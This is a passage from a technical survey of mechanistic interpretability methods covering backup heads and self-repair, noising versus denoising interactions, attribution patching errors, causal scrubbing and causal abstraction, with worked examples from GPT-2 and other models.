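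This is good evidence for standing opposition on one task, but Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights were linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the mix of counterweights and relays may differ elsewhere. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing it does, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

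In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated reduced opposition to the answer from other kinds of repair on the IOI task. They zero-ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer but now suppressed it less, and 0.51 came from the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. Normalization accounted for most of the rest. The 0.51 may include other components opposing the answer less, so it doesn't measure backups alone.

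Their results also suggest that self-repair is a smaller problem in larger models, at least on this task. When they removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M compensated for all of it, but Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that the suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and only 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model had less suppression to lift.

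### Finding backup heads

In the intact model, a backup head that does nothing until other heads fail looks the same as an irrelevant head. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure each remaining head's ablation effect twice, first with the primary heads present and then with them ablated, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the three name movers and eight documented backups in the IOI circuit. The ranking had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The best score from the intact model reached only 0.665. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Holding the normalization factor fixed raised the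 AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, which rules out normalization as the source of the signal.

The backups' response also helps preserve the logit difference. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the backups at their intact outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. However, the backups were already active in the intact model, where together they directly contributed 0.57 logits, compared with 1.68 after the ablation. The method also requires a researcher to know the primary heads in advance, and its rankings were much less accurate outside this well-studied example. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the rankings' average rank correlation with separately measured repair was 0.12.

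### Interaction effects

Noising and denoising can disagree about a component because they measure its effect with the rest of the model in different states. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the disagreement as an interaction effect:

denoising score = output(corrupted run with clean component) − output(corrupted run)

noising score = output(clean run) − output(clean run with corrupted component)

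interaction = noising score − denoising score

The denoising score is also called the pure indirect effect. The noising score is this effect plus an interaction term, which is positive if the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model is clean. If the output is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, the interaction is +1 for each input to the AND gate and −1 for each input to the OR gate.

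The interaction can make noising understate a head's importance. Name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) had the highest denoising score of any head on the IOI task, at 2.575 logits, but its interaction of −2.281 reduced its noising score to 0.294, which ranked 12th. Denoising can also understate importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, so restoring a head that detects repeated names had almost no effect, because there was no repetition to detect and little for later heads to use. Noising ranked all nine heads that detect the repetition in the top 26, while denoising ranked only one of them that high.

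How closely the two rankings agree depends heavily on the prompts. The interaction depends on how far the corruption moves the component's activation and the rest of the model, and on how sharply the later computation curves between the clean and corrupted states. It is zero if the later computation is linear over that range. On a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation between the scores was 0.996. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The lowest value was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than, a task where the model completes a year with a later one.

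Two rankings can agree closely even if both are incomplete. With swapped names, noising would leave all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26, but with unrelated names it ranks one of them second.

A negative interaction also doesn't identify which other components are involved. The four backups that resemble name movers all had one, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the noising scores of three of the four changed by at most 0.02. Those three interactions may therefore not come from duplicating the name movers' work. Some other backups' scores did grow, including one that went from 0.05 to 0.31. The small changes don't contradict the rise from 0.57 to 1.68 that Gong and colleagues found, because those figures are sums of eight heads' direct contributions. A noising score also includes the responses of later components, which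 can offset a larger direct contribution.

Interactions between groups can be just as large. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit added 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit was intact and subtracted 1.08 when it was ablated, so no single score can describe their importance in both cases.

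### Estimating patching effects with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 36,864 MLP neurons, so testing each neuron on even one prompt takes tens of thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

Here a is the activation's current value, a′ is the value a patch would insert, and ∇M(a) is the gradient of the output metric M with respect to the activation. Computing all the estimates takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass.

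The formula assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Suppose the metric is f(a) = min(a, 1) and a patch moves a from 2 to 0. The true change is f(0) − f(2) = −1, but the function is flat at a = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimate is 0 × (−2) = 0. For a patch from 0 to 2, the formula overestimates the change, giving 2 when the true change is 1.

Averaging the gradient along the path, a technique called integrated gradients, corrects both errors. Between 2 and 0, the gradient is 0 for half of the path and 1 for the other half, so the average is 1/2, and 1/2 × (−2) = −1. EAP-IG applies this technique to edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores edges instead of components. One version averages the gradient while moving from one prompt's input to the other's. A slower version moves the activations layer by layer, which is closer to the example. AtP*, another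 variant of attribution patching, targets specific failures of the method, including effects that cancel out.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. With δ = a′ − a, they write the true effect as

effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The second term reflects the curvature of everything between the activation and the output. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to it (correlation 0.04). Zhang and Wang compute the term with one additional backward pass per component and add it to the estimate. For large patches, they split the path into steps and apply the correction at each one.

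The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

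The correction worked well in two of these cases. In Pythia-410M, the patch was too large for a single step, so the one-step correction more than doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left an error of nearly 50%. The method also relies on a smooth metric, and min(a, 1) is not smooth. At a = 2, its second derivative is also zero, so a one-step correction leaves the estimate at 0. Five steps give −0.8, because two of the five gradients come from the sloping part of the function.

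### Good circuits from imperfect estimates

Despite these errors, attribution methods are good at finding circuits. *MIB* measured how far each method's circuits were from perfect faithfulness across several models, tasks and circuit sizes. EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best overall. Exact edge patching had the lowest error on the IOI task in GPT-2 small (0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG), but in Qwen-2.5 its error was 0.49, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG and 0.72 for random circuits.

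An approximation can score higher than exact patching on *MIB* because the benchmark scores whole circuits. Exact patching measures the effect of each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating thousands of edges together. Exact patching was also so slow that *MIB* used fewer prompts for it.

The number of prompts matters because effects vary so much between them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found high variability. The approximations EAP and EAP-IG added further noise. An exact result from a handful of prompts can therefore be a worse guide to a model's general behaviour than an approximate one from many. Across three tasks and three models, resampling the prompts, paraphrasing them or changing the method's settings often produced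 very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled datasets and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

### When estimates need exact checks

Averaging over more prompts reduces random error but not systematic error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching tends to misjudge the same components in the same direction. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On factual prompts, correcting for each component's typical error, learned from a few exact measurements, reduced the error in average effects by 75–79%.

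Checking estimates by patching only the components with the largest ones can catch false positives, but it misses components like the one in the min(a, 1) example, whose estimate is zero. Zhang and colleagues instead used part of their computation to patch a sample of components with both high and low estimates, then used the median error in that sample to correct the remaining estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17–26% compared with using the same amount of computation to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

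Estimates are enough when the aim is to narrow down thousands of components, or to propose a circuit that the researcher will then test by actually ablating everything outside it. Exact patching is necessary for claims about a particular component, especially claims that it is unimportant, harms performance, or only just belongs in a circuit. In Zhang and Wang's example from the IOI task in GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

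Exact patching of one component at a time doesn't solve the problem of backups. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, exact single-head ablation identified backup heads slightly less well than attribution patching did (AUC 0.603 compared with 0.650). Comparing AtP* estimates from before and after removing the name movers raised the AUC to 0.938, almost as high as the same comparison with exact ablation. If a model may contain backups, ablating the primary heads first matters more than measuring every effect exactly.

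## Can an intervention confirm an explanation of how the model works?

A patching score measures how much an activation affects the output, but not what the activation represents. An explanation of the mechanism must cover what a component computes and how later components use the result. Researchers test such explanations by predicting what particular interventions will do.

Suppose a model adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher thinks that one hidden unit stores x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), the unit should hold 3, and the output is 6. There are two ways to test the idea:

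- Causal scrubbing replaces the unit's activation with its value on an input where x + y is also 3, such as (0, 3, 8). The prediction is that the output stays 6.
- The causal abstraction approach uses an interchange intervention from an input where the sum differs, such as (4, 5, 6). The unit should now hold 9 while z is still 3, so the prediction is 12.

| What happens in the model | Output after patching from (0, 3, 8) | Output after patching from (4, 5, 6) |
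|---|---|---|
| The unit stores x + y, and the model uses it | 6 | 12 |
| The unit stores x, and y reaches the output another way | 5 | 9 |
| The unit stores x + y, but the model never reads it | 6 | 6 |

A unit that no later computation uses passes the first test because changing it cannot affect the output. The full version of causal scrubbing deals with this by also replacing everything the explanation leaves out.

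### The scrubbing algorithm

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation). The researcher first writes the explanation as a graph of named quantities. Here x and y feed into a sum, and the sum and z feed into the output. The researcher also states which part of the network computes each quantity. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

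1. For each quantity that feeds the output, it draws a new input that gives this quantity the same value. For (1, 2, 3), it might draw (0, 3, 8) for the sum and (7, 1, 3) for z.
2. It does the same for whatever feeds those quantities. The sum in (0, 3, 8) comes from x = 0 and y = 3, so it might draw (0, 9, 4) for x and (5, 3, 2) for y.
3. It takes all the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant from randomly chosen inputs.

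The network now runs on a mixture of unrelated inputs, but if the explanation is right, the answer is still 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. If the model gets x + y through a route the explanation omits, that route carries numbers from a random input, and the answer will usually be wrong.

A component can lie on several paths to the output, so the algorithm gives each path its own copy of the component and its own inputs. This makes the test strict, but it also takes a lot of computation because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

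The score is the share of "loss recovered", where loss measures how badly the model does on the task:

loss recovered = (L random − L scrubbed) / (L random − L model)

L model is the intact model's loss, L scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L random is its loss when its answers are shuffled among the inputs. A perfect explanation scores 100%.

### Parentheses and induction

Redwood first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Earlier work suggested that two heads check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and that a third checks that no stretch running to the end of the string has more opening than closing ones.

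This explanation recovered 88% of the loss. The score rose to 93% when the researchers added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. They could not clearly tell from the original 88% that anything was missing. They then made the explanation more specific, which allows more replacements and so makes the test harder. The score was 88% when they specified how the first check gets its information, 84% when they broke the second check down by position, and 72% when they did both.

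The 72% score is hard to judge. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, compared with 4.30 for shuffled answers. But only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.57, which is a score of 87% on the same scale. Redwood's researchers pointed out that their explanation did worse than a constant guess, but they still considered it meaningful because the original model is extremely confident, so its errors after scrubbing greatly increase the loss. The scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

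The second case was induction, the ability to continue "A B … A" with "B", in a two-layer model with only attention heads. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records which token came before each position. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token there. This account recovered only 35% of the loss. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting more first-layer information reach it, and treating three heads that attend to repeats of the current token as a special case. The standard account therefore seems to describe part of the mechanism but miss much of what the model uses.

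Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later said he had made a substantial mistake in thinking he knew what "loss explained" meant. He still considered the metric the most reasonable one available. He thought the low scores showed that the explanations were incomplete, and the scores were part of the reason the team stopped working on interpretability.

### False explanations that pass

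A high score can also mislead. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes a model that has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. A right guess earns 2 points in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy mode and 20 in hard mode. The model can also answer "I don't know" for 0 points, so it guesses in easy mode, declines in hard mode, and averages 0.25 points.

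Suppose a researcher claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. To scrub a hard case, the algorithm looks for inputs that this explanation says should produce the same answer. Half of them are easy cases where the model happened to guess the bit that is correct for the hard case. The scrubbed model therefore earns 10 points on half of the hard cases, and its average rises to about 2.6. This happens because choosing replacements according to the false explanation gives the model information about the right answers.

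Errors can also cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) describes a model that should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but that returns the first bit instead, so it is wrong half of the time. If a researcher wrongly claims that it returns the second bit, scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random. The model is still wrong half of the time, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. This can also happen in models that do better than chance. In another example, a model adds up a list of digits but always gives an answer 2 too high. An explanation that ignores the list's last entry, which is either +1 or −1, makes some errors larger and others smaller, but the average error is still 2.

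Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs, which would expose both mistakes. Defenders of the method have replied that researchers sometimes only want to explain average performance, and that an input-by-input comparison would penalize an explanation for leaving out random noise. That is a fair reason to use the average when explaining why a model does well on a task, but not when making a claim about which bit the model reads.

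Other limits come from the dataset. If two features always occur together, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. If no other input shares the relevant property, there is nothing to swap in. Scrubbing also can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same result when the explanation treats the whole computation as one step. Dividing the computation into smaller steps can solve that problem, but this makes the explanation longer and the test more computationally intensive.

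Redwood Research acknowledged most of these problems from the start. One was that an explanation can look better than it is if it omits components that work against the right answer. Redwood proposed letting an opponent add details to the explanation and checking whether the score changes. In the hash game, the opponent could add that the mode matters. Hard cases could then be swapped only with other hard cases, which would remove the extra points. The researchers had not worked out how to combine explanations that divide the computation in incompatible ways, and they suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

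### Matching a network to a causal model

Causal abstraction starts from a causal model, a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. In the addition example, the rules are s = x + y and output = s + z. The network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the simpler model:

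translate(network after intervention) = simpler model after translated intervention

Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this framework to describe activation patching, causal tracing, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis in common terms. In this framework, an ordinary patching experiment tests a very simple causal model in which the input affects a component, which affects the output. That model doesn't specify what the component represents.

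Researchers can test an explanation without writing down the full translation. They choose a base input and a source input, make the same swap in the network and the simpler model, and compare the outputs. The share of swaps where the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Even an IIA of 100% doesn't establish a full abstraction, because the test only compares outputs, and intermediate variables can disagree without changing the output. If a network always gives the same answer, any causal model that always gives that answer will score 100%, whatever its intermediate steps.

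A faithfulness test, by contrast, needs only a list of components or connections. For the adder, it could show that the unit belongs to a sufficient circuit, but not that it stores x + y. An interchange intervention tests that interpretation by checking whether the model gives a specific wrong answer, 12 instead of 6. But it leaves the rest of the network running, so high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't show that the model uses only the named variables.

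IIA also depends on which interventions the researcher samples. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) gives the example of swapping each variable with probability 0.1 or 0.5. Using 0.5 is a much more severe test, so the two scores support different claims. Asiaee recommends reporting how the inputs and interventions were sampled, along with a confidence interval that remains valid if researchers check results as they go. The interval can show that an apparent difference between two explanations is only sampling noise, but not that the sampled interventions were the right ones.

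### Searching for a variable

Early versions of the method required researchers to guess where a network stored each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since testing the wrong locations could miss a causal structure that exists. A network may also spread a variable such as x + y across many neurons, so that no single neuron stores it.

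Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, uses training to search for the location of each variable in the causal model. It rotates the activation space and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until swapping those coordinates changes the output in the way the causal model predicts. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues used a version of this method on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and found a match to a causal model with two true-or-false variables.

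In the simplest case, the variable corresponds to a single direction v of length 1. Patching it from a source activation into a base activation gives

h new = h base + [v · (h source − h base)] v

Patching along a direction v changes the activation only along v. The method searches for a direction whose patch has the predicted effect, but the intact model may not use that direction.

### The subspace illusion

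*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that a patch along a direction can have the expected effect through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first tracks a feature, such as which of two names repeats, but no later component uses it. The second is always 0, although later components do use it.

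The source activation is (1, 0), the base is (−1, 0), and v is (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the activations is (2, 0). Its component along v has length √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1), giving (0, 1). The second coordinate has changed, so the output changes. The patch has taken the feature's value from the first coordinate, which the model does not read, and written it into the second, which the model normally leaves unused.

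This can look like a perfect explanation. Suppose the model actually relies on a third coordinate that tracks the feature, and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The source (1, 0, 1) gives 1, and the base (−1, 0, −1) gives −1. The same patch produces (0, 1, −1), which gives 2 − 1 = 1. This matches the source output exactly, even though the patch did not change the third coordinate.

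Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They trained a direction in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where the original circuit analysis had found no important role for MLPs. Patching along the direction shifted the model's answer substantially, while patching the layer's whole activation had almost no effect. They then split the direction into a part that the MLP's output weights transmit and a part that those weights map to zero. The second part did nothing by itself, but removing it eliminated most of the effect. For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream, at a location where the circuit analysis predicted the relevant information would be. When they removed the part of this direction that the name movers' weights map to zero, most of the effect remained.

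On factual recall, they found directions in MLP layers that made the model give another subject's answer, again relying partly on a component that the next step discards. They also showed that such a patch corresponds closely to a rank-one edit of the weights, the type ROME makes. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. An edit can create a new route to the answer without changing the one the model normally uses.

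### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad and would reject explanations that most people, including Makelov and colleagues, would consider good. They also attributed the illusions in the experiments to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

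A short calculation shows why the definition is hard to get right. Suppose activations vary along a unit vector u and affect the output only through their component along a unit vector w. For a given change in the feature, a patch along a unit vector v changes the output in proportion to (u · v)(v · w). This product is largest when v lies halfway between u and w. Unless u and w are identical, this best direction includes a component that doesn't affect the output, even when the intact model uses the feature.

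If u · w = 0.8, patching the whole activation has an effect of 0.8, and patching the best single direction has an effect of 0.9. If u · w = 0, as in the two-coordinate example, the effects are 0 and 0.5. So a direction with an unread part isn't necessarily illusory. It is a much stronger warning if one direction has a large effect when the whole activation has none, although other information in the activation could also cancel the effect of a genuine direction.

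Both sides accept that these patches change the output, and Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching in general. The two sides disagree about what else must be shown before a direction counts as part of an explanation. Makelov and colleagues want evidence that the intact model uses the same route, such as agreement with an independent circuit analysis. Wu and colleagues think a patch in a distributed representation may ordinarily rely on a part of the activation that later layers don't read, so they don't accept such reliance as a test for illusions.

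### Flexible maps and unnatural activations

DAS limits the search to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, an arbitrarily flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm. If an activation still contains enough information to identify the input, the map can compute the algorithm's variables itself and then produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the researcher credits the network with computation done by the map.

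In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible maps reached 100% IIA on the IOI task even with randomly initialized language models, which can't do the task. A high IIA therefore supports an explanation only in combination with an assumption about how networks encode information. This doesn't show that every DAS result is uninformative, because DAS uses a rotation, which has far less freedom. Researchers who allow more complicated maps need a way to decide when a map has become too powerful, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way.

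In their paper on divergent representations, Grant and colleagues found that several common intervention methods push activations off-distribution. They distinguish harmless departures, which change only what later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use. In the two-coordinate example, moving the first coordinate to 0 is harmless, but moving the second to 1 is pernicious. They also modified a training loss to keep patched activations closer to natural ones, which reduces the risk of pernicious departures but doesn't rule them out. An activation can also look natural by itself but be inconsistent with the rest of the run.

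In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of methods that split activations into candidate features, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) suggest several controls for feature edits: making an edit that should do nothing, making other edits of the same size, using replacement values that occur naturally, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour. These controls can rule out particular alternative explanations, such as general damage from a large edit.

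### Stating the assumptions

Papers often leave the reader to work out which alternatives an experiment has ruled out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper from May of that year, ask authors to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the measured effect would establish the causal claim. For activation patching, these include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They want authors to:

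- state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, analyse what happens if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers. None had a section dedicated to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and another three did so partially.

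They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had a dedicated section, and that 19 to 26 gave a validation score instead of an argument about assumptions, depending on how disagreements between coders were resolved. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. They also agreed little on whether papers disclosed assumptions (Cohen's kappa 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

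The smaller audit is better evidence about what papers disclose, although one person coded it and Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random. Some of its judgements are also debatable. It records the IOI paper as having no test that could have counted against its claims, but Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and reported sets of heads for which the circuit failed the test.
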